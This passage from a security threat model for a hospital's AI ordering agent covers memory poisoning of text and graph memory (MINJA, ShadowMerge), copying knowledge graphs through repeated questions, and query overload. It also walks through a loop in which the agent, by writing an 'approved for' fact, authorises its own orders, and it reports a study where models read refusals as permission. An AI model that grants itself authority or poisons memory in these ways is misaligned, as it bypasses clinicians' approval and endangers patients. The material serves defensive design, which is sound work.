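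On balance, a new technique seems unnecessary. The attacker does the same thing to the network as in any other evasion or backdoor attack, which the existing entries describe well. Exploiting a reasoning shortcut is also evasion, and a shortcut that arises without an attacker is a design fault, which ATLAS doesn't catalogue. ATLAS does lack a mitigation, however, and a single new one could apply to several existing techniques. The proposed entry, *Test Intermediate Symbols*, would have defenders compare a sample of the network's symbols with human labels, with and without suspected triggers, and calculate the reachability of the most harmful answers.

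## When does a symbolic layer give an agent too much power?

Rules can limit what a model's output does, as the backdoor experiments showed, but they can also turn that output into an action. An agent has too much power over a symbolic layer when it can write the facts or rules that decide what it may do. For example, the hospital might bar the ordering agent from sending orders to the pharmacy. But if a rule sends every approved order, and the agent can record that a pharmacist approved one, the agent can still send orders.

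### OWASP's three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. The cause can be an attack, such as prompt injection, or a mistake, such as misreading a letter.

The three causes of excessive agency (too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy) apply to writing facts, editing rules and letting rules trigger actions. The hospital examples in the table are a synthesis.

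| Power | Too many functions | Too many permissions | Too much autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to the graph | A tool for recording allergies can also merge patients' records | The extractor's account can change facts about drugs as well as patients | A new triple cancels a warning before anyone reviews it |
| Editing rules | A tool for explaining rules can also save changes to them | The agent's account can edit the live rules, not just a test copy | A model's suggested exception takes effect without a pharmacist's approval |
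| Rules that trigger actions | A rule meant to draft orders can also send them | The rule engine uses an administrator's account for every request | A derived conclusion sends an order that no doctor has signed |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a review of the agent's accounts and tools will not reveal what the rules do with the facts it writes. The hospital can estimate that indirect power in three steps:

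1. List every relation that the agent can add or delete.
2. Find each rule or axiom that uses a listed relation, including after "no" or "unless", and add its conclusion to the list.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing new appears.

The agent may be able to influence any permission or action on the final list. The method overestimates the agent's power, because a rule may also need facts that the agent cannot change, but reviewers can use the list to decide what to check.

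OWASP recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions it needs, running those tools under the requesting user's identity, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The system that receives the agent's request should check it against policy rather than leave the decision to the model. OWASP lists logging and rate limits only as ways to reduce damage. A limit on the number of writes offers especially weak protection for an ontology, because one changed axiom can affect thousands of drug-patient pairs.

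### The 2026 ranking and the agentic list

Excessive Agency rose to third place in 2026, as LLM03. Practitioners' views and the incident data both supported the move, and Invicti says the two matched more clearly on it than on any other change in the ranking. Citadelo, a security-testing company, says OWASP's remedies changed little from the previous edition because the three causes of Excessive Agency stayed the same.

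*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the ten entries of the separate agentic list alongside real incidents. It linked Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) to leaked credentials that let agents operate beyond their intended scope, and Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) to an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions.

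TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines ASI03 more broadly, as the risk that agents may unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak inherited access. It also includes poisoned RAG data and embeddings in ASI06, so that category overlaps with Data and Model Poisoning in the LLM list.

LLM03 alone covers the hospital's extractor, whose database account has too many permissions. The ordering agent requires three entries: LLM03 for the access its designers gave it, ASI03 for the ways it could extend that access, and ASI06 for what it remembers.

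### How an agent can authorise itself

Suppose that the hospital wants routine orders to go through without waiting for a doctor's signature, and adds this rule:

*If drug d is approved for patient p, and the agent has drafted an order for d for p, then send the order to the pharmacy.*

The agent can also write to the graph, so that it can record what other clinics report. The loop then runs as follows:

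1. A letter from an allergy clinic says that amoxicillin may suit patient 17 after further tests.
2. The agent misreads the letter and writes the triple (amoxicillin, approved for, patient 17).
3. A doctor asks for an antibiotic, and the agent drafts an order for amoxicillin.
4. The reasoner finds that both conditions hold and derives permission to send the order.
5. The agent uses that permission, and the order goes to the pharmacy.

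The allergy rule still produces a warning, but the order now goes through even if nobody reads it. An attacker could start the same sequence by forging the letter.

The second step turns a report into a permission. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that descriptive information needs an explicit grant before it can direct a plan, a tool call or a workflow. Even accurate information can cause harm. If the clinic did approve amoxicillin for a supervised test last year, the triple could be accurate, but it wouldn't permit anyone to prescribe the drug today.

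*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) measured how often a model makes this mistake with an agent's own records. For three rounds, the researchers added the agent's log entries to its history, and neutral text to a control group's. The model that maintained the memory created 171 permission records supported only by the agent's log, compared with 4 in the control group. In nearly all the failures that came from the log, the model had misread a request for help, a refusal or an order as permission.

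The rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. Legitimate work was affected more, falling 14.3 points below the control group by the third round. The damage built up over time, and adding the log entries only once had no effect. The hospital's rule could lead to a worse result, because it would accept all 171 records as valid.

### Separating proposal, approval and execution

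The loop breaks if the agent that proposes an action cannot also approve it. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a design with three separate steps. The agent makes a proposal, which is untrusted and reversible, a fixed procedure authorises or refuses it, and the system carries it out only if it is authorised. In the hospital, the agent would draft the order, a pharmacist would approve it, and the ordering system would send it.

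The ordering system should send order a only if there is an approval g that meets four conditions:

- author(g) is an authorised approver
- author(g) ≠ proposer(a)
- hash(g) = hash(a), so the approval is for exactly this order
- g is unused and still valid when the system sends a

The first two conditions prevent the agent from approving its own orders, as long as it cannot write under a pharmacist's name. The rules need similar protection. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), one person drafts each policy, two others approve it, and the agents cannot write to the policy store.

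The third condition stops an agent from getting approval for one order and then changing the dose. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) ties each approval to the exact contents of a file and lets the approval be used only once. Both restrictions were added after the paper's own measurements showed they were necessary.

Approvals can also become outdated. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three products. In 12, an action went beyond what the approval covered, and in the other 5, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script. The paper's check, applied at the moment of each write, blocked 28 writes in LangChain that the standard software would have made without authority.

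An action may go ahead even after a person rejects it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) audited workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating tasks, and found that 4 of 59 comparable workflows ran the protected action after someone chose "Reject". CrewAI, a framework for running groups of agents, lost 336 of 672 approvals when it restored interrupted work. The hospital should test approvals as well as rejections, because a lost approval could delay treatment.

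Restricting who can write "approved for" does not close every route to permission. Suppose an axiom states that any drug on a patient's discharge list is approved for that patient, and the agent can edit the list. The reasoner will derive the approval from the agent's edit. The hospital therefore has to check the source of every premise as well as the final permission. A cautious rule would be:

trust(conclusion) = the lowest trust level among its premises

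Symbolic systems have an advantage here because the reasoner's trace lists those premises. *MemLineage* (2026) applies a similar idea to agent memory, blocking sensitive actions whose justification derives from untrusted records while preserving useful recall. A step that depends on a missing fact needs separate treatment because there is no source to check. The rule may also block much ordinary work, because a language model extracted most of the hospital's facts. Pharmacists would have to review the facts that permissions depend on most often.

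### Poisoning text memory

Some agents store their long-term memory of facts, past tasks and procedures as text, and others store it as a graph.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called MINJA on text memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares the agent's memory with other users but cannot edit it directly. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to record a false reasoning step, such as that one patient's data are now under another patient's number. They then shorten the questions until the stored record resembles a normal request. When someone asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the record and copies its reasoning.

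The researchers tested three agents based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, including one that answered questions about two large collections of medical records. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agent followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of attacks. The effect on a patient resembles that of a false identity link, although here the link exists only in text. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that working systems accumulate far more legitimate records, which may compete with the planted ones.

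Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on text memory. The attacker cannot talk to the agent but plants content in web pages, emails and other material it reads. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Average result | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stored the attacker's content | 34.3% | 66.7% |
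| Stored content influenced a later session | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| Both steps succeeded (calculated) | About 5% | About 43% |

The last row gives the product of the two rates, averaged across attack types. Hermes saves information more freely and puts its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a tool. The features that help Hermes remember useful information also make it easier to poison.

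Filters for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, caught 84.4% of those that contained recognisable signs, such as commands to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experiences.

Checks on the memory itself seem more effective. *HEAMS* (2026) used 360 MPBench attacks to test MilaMem, another memory system. Without checks, poisoned memories influenced 60% of answers. This fell to 11.4%, or 41 attacks, when a language model screened new memories and a second check screened retrieved ones. The results cover the memory system as a whole, so they do not show how well the checks would protect a graph.

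### Poisoning graph memory

*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on graph memory that exploits a graph's ability to store two conflicting values for the same relation. For instance, a hospital's graph might record that drug X leaves the body through the kidneys. An attacker who uses the same memory mentions in a normal message that it leaves through the liver. The extractor stores both values, and a later question about drug X retrieves them both.

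Without ever seeing the graph, the attacker uses public text to guess which entity a question will retrieve and how the system will name the relation. They then word a message so that the extractor should turn it into the intended triple.

The main tests used Mem0, a library for agent memory, with GPT-5.5 as both the extractor and the answering model. Each of the 113 runs began with 20 unrelated interactions, one true statement about the target and one attack, followed by five questions about the target, for a total of 565 questions. The table gives the average success rates of this attack and three others that the researchers adapted to the same setting.

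| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| A plain false statement | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 29.3% |
| GragPoison, adapted | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 93.8% |

When the system retrieved the false relation, it ranked that relation first 91.6% of the time. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, so routine tests would probably not reveal the attack. Rewording messages before storing them had no effect on average, because the new wording usually kept the same entity, relation and value.

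The attack also succeeded 80% of the time with Graphiti, though this test covered only ten tool-use targets. The graphs in all these tests were small. Doubling the number of background interactions to 40 left the success rate at 90%, but a hospital's graph would contain far more facts.

ShadowMerge depends on the system leaving the conflict unresolved. A SHACL shape could allow only one value for a relation and flag the second. With an OWL axiom that has the same aim, a reasoner may instead conclude that kidneys and liver are two names for one thing, unless another axiom defines them as distinct. Neither method works for allergies and other relations that can correctly have several values. Luo and colleagues suggest checking who wrote each value and whether that person may change that relation, but they did not test this defence.

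### Which entries apply?

ATLAS covers most of these attacks on agents. The matching is a synthesis.

| Attack | ATLAS | OWASP | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a false memory that the agent's model reads | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | LLM05, ASI06 | Use as it stands |
| Adding a conflicting value to graph memory | Memory, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | LLM05, ASI06 | Reinterpret |
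| Switching off human approval or connecting the agent to other rules | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | LLM03, ASI03 | Use as it stands |
| Using an agent's write tool to send data to an attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | LLM02, LLM03, ASI02 (Tool Misuse) | Use as it stands |
| Using an agent's tools to delete the graph | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | LLM03, ASI02 | Use as it stands |
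| Getting an agent to write a fact that a rule treats as permission | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | LLM03, ASI03 | Proposed sub-technique |

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the technique as manipulating the context that an agent's language model uses. That definition fits MINJA, but in the hospital's loop the reasoner reads the false approval, which may never return to the model's context. AML.T0086 does not cover this case either, because it concerns data that leaves through a tool rather than a permission that the agent gains.

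The proposed sub-technique, *Permission Fact Injection*, would add two defences: only approvers can write facts that grant permission, and the system checks every premise behind a derived permission. It should not have a maturity rating until someone tests the whole attack, because the experiment with log entries did not involve an attacker. If the loop starts by accident, OWASP's LLM03 is the better label.

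### Policy engines and the Agent Control Standard

Symbolic rules can also restrict an agent. A policy engine is a program that receives a proposed action, compares it with written rules and allows or refuses it. The following policy uses Rego, a language for such rules:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "send_order"
    input.order.drug in data.approved_drugs
    not input.order.warning
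}
```

The first line denies every request unless a rule allows it. The rule then allows an order if the drug is on the approved list and there is no warning. The same request and data always produce the same decision, and no prompt can make the engine grant an exception.

The last condition is wrong because it also holds when the warning field is missing, which could happen if a contradiction halts the reasoner. A safer condition would require the field warning_check to equal "passed", so that a missing result fails the condition.

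A policy engine protects only the actions that pass through it. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which OWASP took over in 2026, sets out how agent platforms should provide hooks, points where outside software can inspect and control what an agent does. According to CIO Influence, a hook activates when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls another agent. The policy can then allow, deny or modify the action before it takes effect.

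In the hospital, a hook on memory storage could stop the agent from writing "approved for". But the events CIO Influence lists do not include a reasoner deriving a conclusion. If the ordering system acts directly on the reasoner's output, the hospital needs another check between the two.

Pillar Security, which contributes to the standard, says that version 0.1.0 has a small mandatory core and several optional layers. One optional layer tracks where data came from. A hospital that adopted only the core would need its own way to trace an approval back to the agent.

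Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS. Its main component is a file that defines when and how to evaluate an agent's policies, and it works with policy languages such as Rego. A hospital should check which ACS a supplier means.

### Automated reasoning checks

An automated reasoning check tests a model's answer against a formal version of a written policy. Amazon Web Services has offered such checks in its Bedrock Guardrails product since August 2025. They work in three steps:

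1. A model translates the written policy into logical rules, which staff review and correct.
2. When an assistant answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into the same logical terms.
3. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, tests the answer against the rules.

Let P be the policy, F the facts in the question and C the claim in the answer. The solver first confirms that P and F can be true together, since anything would follow from a contradiction. It then applies these tests:

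- C is valid if P ∧ F ∧ ¬C is impossible.
- C is invalid if P ∧ F ∧ C is impossible.
- Otherwise, the policy does not settle the question.

For example, suppose the policy forbids amoxicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy and, according to the question, patient 17 has one. The claim "amoxicillin is permitted" contradicts the policy, so the solver marks it invalid and can also report which rule caused the conflict.

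The solver's proof covers only the formal statements, so a wrong translation or a false fact can still produce a wrong result. Similarly, *AAM/5C* notes that if an agent gives a policy engine false context, the engine returns a "deterministic and false verdict". An action can also pass the check and still be inappropriate. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that poisoned memory can lead an agent to choose a tool that is authorised but wrong for the situation.

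### When the formal policy is wrong

Small changes in wording can alter a formal policy. Suppose the written policy says that allergic patients may receive amoxicillin only if an allergist has approved it and a nurse will monitor them:

Correct: give → (¬allergy ∨ (approved ∧ monitored))

Wrong: give → (¬allergy ∨ approved ∨ monitored)

The two versions give the same result for every patient without a penicillin allergy. For an allergic patient, the correct version permits the drug only with both safeguards, while the wrong one permits it with either. A test on randomly chosen patients could easily miss the difference, because most patients are not allergic.

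Published accuracy figures are of little use in judging this risk. Amazon advertises verification accuracy of "up to 99%", which is a best case. In a 2025 paper, Bayless and colleagues, also from Amazon, described a method that translates each statement several times and checks whether the translations agree. They reported soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never certified an invalid statement as valid. A system can achieve high soundness partly by certifying few statements, so buyers also need to know how many correct answers it fails to certify.

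Nobody appears to have published an error rate for translating hospital prescribing policies into logic, but even small errors add up quickly. If a model translates each rule in a 50-rule policy correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole policy is correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

A solver can help find such errors. The hospital could have two people or models translate the policy separately, then use the solver to find a case where the two versions give different answers. In the example above, the solver would return the case of an allergic patient with one safeguard but not the other, and a pharmacist could decide which answer is right. If both translators made the same mistake, this check would miss it.

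A correct translation can still omit a case that the written policy never considered. The Rego rule would allow an approved drug that is unsafe in pregnancy if nobody had written a warning for it. Refusing by default does not help, because an existing rule allows the order. An automated reasoning check might mark the order valid for the same reason. Pharmacists could look for omissions by running the policy on past orders they had refused and investigating each one it allowed.

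## What can leak from a symbolic layer, and what can overload it?

An attacker who cannot change a graph or a rule may still be able to query it. In one experiment, 1,000 well-chosen questions were enough to copy most of a knowledge graph. Secrets in a symbolic layer are hard to protect because they can be inferred from facts that nobody thought to hide. Queries can also overload the layer: a single one that makes a database follow too many links can tie it up for hours.

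### A diagnosis that follows from a prescription

Suppose that the hospital lets billing clerks see which drugs patients take but hides the diagnoses. Patient 23 takes riluzole, a drug whose only licensed use is to treat ALS, a fatal nerve disease. A clerk can then work out the diagnosis:

1. Patient 23 takes riluzole (a visible triple).
2. Everyone who takes riluzole has ALS (an axiom in the ontology).
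3. So patient 23 has ALS (from 1 and 2).

Hiding the triple (patient 23, has diagnosis, ALS) achieves little, because the reasoner will derive it again. If the program also removes the derived fact from its answers, the clerk can still make the last inference without the reasoner. Hiding the ontology doesn't help much either, since line 2 is in any drug handbook. A language model trained on such handbooks might even output the diagnosis when the clerk asks what the drug is for.

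The axiom is a simplification, because doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for unlicensed uses. The clerk's conclusion is therefore very likely rather than certain, but it still breaches the patient's privacy.

The hospital could hide the prescription too, but a warning that a new drug interacts with riluzole would reveal it. A refusal can also reveal that a patient has a sensitive diagnosis, if the assistant replies "you may not see this" only when there is one.

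### Controlled query evaluation

Controlled query evaluation is a method for preventing this kind of disclosure. As Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, describe it, a policy states what is secret, and a program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it. The censor withholds or distorts any answer that could lead to a breach of the policy. If O is the ontology, V is everything the user has seen so far and s is a secret, the censor has to ensure that:

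s ∉ Cn(O ∪ V)

As before, Cn stands for everything that follows from a set of statements. For patient 23, the prescription and the axiom together imply the diagnosis, so the censor has to withhold the prescription.

The aim is an optimal censor, which gives as many answers as it can without revealing a secret. More than one censor may be optimal. Suppose that drugs A and B each have many uses, but doctors prescribe them together only for one disease, and it is secret which patients have it. If a patient takes both drugs, one optimal censor reveals A and hides B, while another does the reverse. There is no logical reason to prefer either, but a nurse who cannot see that the patient takes B may miss a dangerous interaction with it.

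The system could avoid choosing by giving only the answers that every optimal censor would allow. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) examines a method that avoids an arbitrary choice. It keeps secrets when users ask yes-or-no questions whose conditions are joined by "and", but that guarantee does not extend to questions joined by "or". The two drugs show why:

1. The user asks whether the patient takes A. One optimal censor hides A, so the system does not confirm it.
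2. The user asks about B, and the system does not confirm that either.
3. The user asks whether the patient takes A or B. Both censors reveal one of the drugs, so the system says yes.
4. If the patient took only one drug, there would be no secret and the system would have confirmed that drug. So the patient takes both.

This fails a demanding standard, under which the user should get the same answers that some other dataset containing no secret would produce.

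Controlled query evaluation does the least harm where users do not need the hidden facts to treat patients. The hospital could apply it to billing clerks and researchers, but the reasoner that checks prescriptions should see every drug. Some versions also need little computation. Cuenca Grau and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for one restricted rule language and apply it to OWL 2 QL, a restricted form of OWL.

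The method protects only against inferences that the ontology contains. If nobody has written the riluzole axiom, the censor will release the prescription to a clerk who has read the handbook. Two clerks can also pool their answers. A language model adds another gap because it can output information from its training that never passed through the censor.

### Copying a graph through its answers

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) make the most direct comparison with plain RAG in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They built knowledge bases from 5,000 company emails and 5,000 doctor-patient conversations, then sent each system 250 questions designed to extract specific information. The table shows the average share of retrieved entities and relations that appeared in the answers when Qwen-Turbo was the answering model.

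| What leaked | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities from emails | 10.2% | 73.6% | 49.7% |
| Relations from emails | 6.3% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Entities from medical conversations | 22.9% | 68.6% | 40.6% |
| Relations from medical conversations | 12.6% | 72.3% | 31.2% |

These are shares of what the system retrieved for each question, not of the whole graph. In the medical graph, the attack on GraphRAG revealed about 5% of all entities after 50 questions and just over 27% after 250. GraphRAG also leaked 727 personal details from the emails, such as phone numbers, compared with 48 for plain RAG. From the medical conversations, the two leaked similar amounts, with 201 items from GraphRAG and 207 from plain RAG.

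In Liu and colleagues' untargeted test on medical conversations with Qwen-Turbo, GraphRAG repeated 238 excerpts from the source documents and plain RAG repeated 121. These counts do not support their conclusion that graph systems leak less of the original text. Both systems received a request for entities and relations, so the test is a poor guide to what plain RAG would reveal if someone asked it for text.

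Other attacks try to copy the whole graph. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a language model keeps a record of what it has found and uses it to choose the next question. With 1,000 questions, it recovered 87% of the entities and 80% of the relations in a GraphRAG graph of clinical guidelines, and about 96% of both from LightRAG. However, only 61% of the relations in the GraphRAG copy were correct, compared with 98% for LightRAG.

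Large graphs are somewhat harder to extract than small ones. In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) divided real, de-identified hospital records into small graphs centred on individual patients and recovered 91% to 96% of the nodes, depending on the system and model. On graphs with more than 5,000 nodes, the figure fell to 64%. Each answer can include only a limited number of neighbours, so the attack misses many of the links around a well-connected node. The results on small graphs therefore don't show that an attacker could copy 90% of a real hospital's graph, although copying one patient's part of it may be enough to do harm.

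A hospital that goes back to plain RAG can still leak its documents. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the attacker builds a knowledge graph from a plain RAG system's answers and uses the gaps in that graph to choose the next question. This covers the hidden documents faster than following up on the last answer or searching by keyword.

### Defences against extraction

Telling the model to keep the graph secret stops crude attacks. In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GraphRAG this instruction, and it refused nearly every request from five of six older attacks. Their own attack, which presents extraction as an ordinary data-processing task, still worked with at most ten questions about each target. Its F1 score ranged from 51.4 to 82.9 out of 100 across four models and two sets of documents.

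They also measured how well other defences worked on the emails with GPT-4o mini as the answering model.

| Defence | F1 of the recovered relations |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1 |
| Instruction not to reveal the graph | 65.6 |
| Limits on the rate and repetition of questions | 65.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock's screening of questions | 47.1 |
| Masking of names and other personal data | 40.5 |
| Decoy fields, with the instruction | 14.5 |

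Rate limits barely helped because the attacker needs few questions and can spread them out. Bedrock blocked 61% of the attack's questions, but the rest were enough to recover much of the graph. Even without defences, in a test with the instruction alone, every attack missed the same 30% of the relations around the targets, mostly because the system rarely retrieved them.

Decoy fields place false names beside the true ones, with an instruction to the model to ignore the false ones in normal answers. The low score is partly due to the false relations that decoys add to the attacker's copy. When Song and colleagues combined decoys with a second change to the records on another model, Qwen3, the attacker still obtained 53% of the true relations, mixed with about ten false ones for each true one. An attacker with another source of information could separate some of the true relations from the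 false ones. Decoys are also a poor fit for a prescribing assistant, because the model might occasionally use a false value. The researchers checked usefulness by comparing the wording of answers with reference answers, which could easily miss one wrong drug.

Gu and colleagues found that cutting the limit on answer length from 200 to 100 tokens noticeably reduced how much of a large graph the attacker recovered. But shorter answers are less useful, and an attacker can ask the model to continue.

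Restricting what each account can retrieve is more dependable, because a model cannot output a record it never receives. The attackers in these studies could query the whole knowledge base. If the hospital applies each user's access rights before retrieval, a clerk on one ward could still copy that ward's records faster than by reading them, but could not copy the rest of the graph. Gu and colleagues also call for fine-grained access control.

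### What an attacker gains from the ontology and the rules

The ontology, the query schema (the list of labels and relations that queries can use) and the rules are valuable even if they contain no patient data. Song and colleagues point out that an organisation's ontology reflects how it models its business, so a competitor might want a copy. An attacker can also use this material to plan a more precise attack:

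- The ontology shows which axiom connects the most drugs to an allergy, and so which one to delete. It may also supply the missing premise for inferring a secret, as with riluzole.
- The schema gives the exact names of relations, so the attacker no longer has to guess how to word a false statement that the extractor will store under the right one.
- The rules reveal their exceptions. Someone who learns that a record of desensitisation cancels the allergy warning knows which triple to forge.

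In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the network-security company Akamai, Meiri (2026) observes that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tool schemas and safeguards before attacking it, so signs of probing can give early warning.

OWASP's Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) applies to this material when the hospital puts it in a model's prompt, which it must do if the ordering agent writes its own queries. SecureFlag, a secure-coding training company, says the exposure matters for security when the hidden text reveals secrets, policy logic or trust boundaries. A rule that only the reasoner reads is outside the entry's usual scope, but someone can still reconstruct it from the warnings it produces.

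Developers should assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, so the allergy rule has to remain safe even when an attacker knows it. The hospital should also keep private facts out of its rules, because a rule that hides patient 88's record from a named doctor reveals a lot about both of them.

The table matches these disclosures to existing entries, again as a synthesis.

| Disclosure | ATLAS | OWASP | Treatment |
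|---|---|---|---|
| Copying facts through repeated questions | RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Use as it stands |
| Finding a password in the graph | RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | LLM02 | Use as it stands |
| Inferring a hidden diagnosis from visible facts | None close | LLM02 | Leave to ordinary software security |
| Learning the ontology, schema or rules | Discover AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013) | LLM08 | Reinterpret |

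MITRE's *RAG Databases* covers an attacker who prompts an AI service to retrieve data from its store, which can include most of an organisation's internal documents. That description fits a knowledge graph well. *RAG Credential Harvesting* covers passwords in documents that someone loaded into the store by mistake. A graph can make those passwords easier to find. If the extractor reads an old IT memo and writes a triple with the relation "has password", one query can list every password stored under that relation. The hospital should scan documents for passwords before extraction and forbid any relation that would hold them.

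The hospital can record disclosure by inference under LLM02, without a new entry, and name controlled query evaluation as a possible defence. Access controls on stored data do not stop this threat, but it also exists in ordinary databases, where a clerk could infer ALS from a drug list. MITRE's CWE catalogue already covers secrets that users can infer from query results (CWE-202).

### Queries with too many paths

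A graph query can ask for every path of a certain length from a starting point. If each node has 20 neighbours, the number of paths with k steps is 20ᵏ:

| Steps | Paths | Time at a million paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.008 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 seconds |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 21 minutes |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 7 hours |

These counts include paths that immediately reverse a step. Excluding them lowers the three-step count to 7,220 and the five-step count to about 2.6 million, which hardly changes the problem. Hubs make the problem worse. If 500 patients have a penicillin allergy, a two-step query that pairs each patient with every other returns 500 × 499 = 249,500 results through a single node.

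A query can overload the symbolic layer without an attacker. A doctor might ask how a drug could be connected to a patient's symptoms, and the model might write a query with no limit on the number of steps. An attacker can do the same deliberately, or plant an instruction that makes the model do it. The load depends on the query language, because SPARQL's unlimited paths test only whether two nodes are connected, whereas a Cypher query can return every route between them.

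### Rules that never end and axioms that cost too much

Some rules create new entities. Suppose that the hospital adds this one to its scheduling system:

*If a patient has an appointment, then there is a later follow-up appointment for that patient.*

If a rule requires every appointment to have a follow-up appointment, each follow-up needs another, and a simple rule engine will keep creating them until it runs out of memory. Many ontology reasoners can detect the repetition and stop.

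A recursive rule that only connects existing entities always terminates, but its output can still be enormous. In a graph of 10,000 entities, one relation can hold up to 10,000² = 100 million triples.

Axioms can require a lot of computation even without recursion. If 30 axioms each place a drug in one of two families without specifying which, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion, combinations. A good reasoner avoids checking most of them, but in some ontologies the choices depend on each other in ways that make this impossible.

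OWL 2 DL, the full version of OWL that reasoners normally support, allows such axioms. The W3C standard also defines three restricted versions, called profiles. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of checking an ontology and its data for contradictions.

| Language | Worst case | Main restriction or use |
|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | N2EXPTIME-complete | Allows "or", "not" and many other constructions |
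| OWL 2 EL | PTIME-complete | Has no general "or" or "not"; suits large class hierarchies |
| OWL 2 RL | PTIME-complete | Cannot conclude that some unnamed thing exists; suits rule engines |
| OWL 2 QL | NLOGSPACE-complete | Has no transitive relations; suits queries over ordinary databases |

For the three profiles, reasoning time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. For OWL 2 DL, it can grow roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), or faster. That formula gives 4.3 billion steps at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. People still use OWL 2 DL because real ontologies rarely come near this worst case, but an attacker who can add axioms can look for combinations that come close to it.

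### Limits and their costs

OWASP's Unbounded Consumption entry (LLM06) and the ATLAS technique Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) both cover a resource-intensive query that the ordering agent writes. A supplier's release may also contain an axiom that slows the reasoner. This may involve no language model, so LLM06 applies only by extension. The proposed Ontology Tampering entry could cover such an axiom if its definition included slowing the reasoner as well as changing its conclusions. Its defences would then need a timing test on each new release.

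A time limit works against any cause of overload, but an attacker can send many queries that each finish just inside it, so the hospital should also limit each user's total computing time. A query or reasoning run that reaches its limit must return an error. If the ordering system treats an unfinished safety check as "no warnings", an attacker can switch warnings off by triggering the limit, just as they can by introducing a contradiction that halts the reasoner.

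A depth limit is the most effective control on path queries. In the earlier example, lowering the limit from five steps to three cuts the number of paths by a factor of 400. But a depth limit does little about hubs, and some legitimate questions need more steps than it allows. For example, a drug may be several levels below its allergy class in the ontology, so limiting the depth of that search could hide a true warning.

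Limits on the number of results protect the network and the user's screen more than the database, which may have to find and sort every match before returning the first hundred. They also slow down someone who is copying the graph. They should not apply to safety warnings, because they could cut off the warning that matters.

Restricted ontology languages exclude axioms that make reasoning slow, whereas a time limit interrupts reasoning that has already started. A program can check whether a release stays within OWL 2 EL and reject it if it does not. EL suits most of a drug ontology, but pharmacists cannot use it to express some medical knowledge, such as that an infection is either bacterial or viral. Reasoning over a restricted ontology can still be slow if the ontology is large enough, so the hospital also needs a time limit.

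The reasoner can also work out entailments in advance, perhaps every night, and store them in the graph, so that a search through several levels of drug classes becomes a single lookup. This moves the work to a time when nobody is waiting, but an allergy recorded in the morning would produce no warning until the next run unless the system updates the entailments at once. Stored entailments can also expose secrets. If the reasoner derives patient 23's diagnosis overnight and saves it as an ordinary triple, an access rule that covers only the diagnosis a doctor entered will not hide the copy. The rule should cover every triple with the relation "has diagnosis", whatever its source.

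## How is the extended threat model written out and tested?

The finished threat model for the hospital consists of a diagram, a list of symbolic assets, a table of threats and a record of tests. A team can produce it in seven steps:

1. Draw the data flows between all the parts, including routine jobs such as the nightly import of the drug ontology.
2. List the symbolic assets, such as facts, identity links, axioms and rules, and everyone who can write to each.
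3. Mark the trust boundaries on the diagram.
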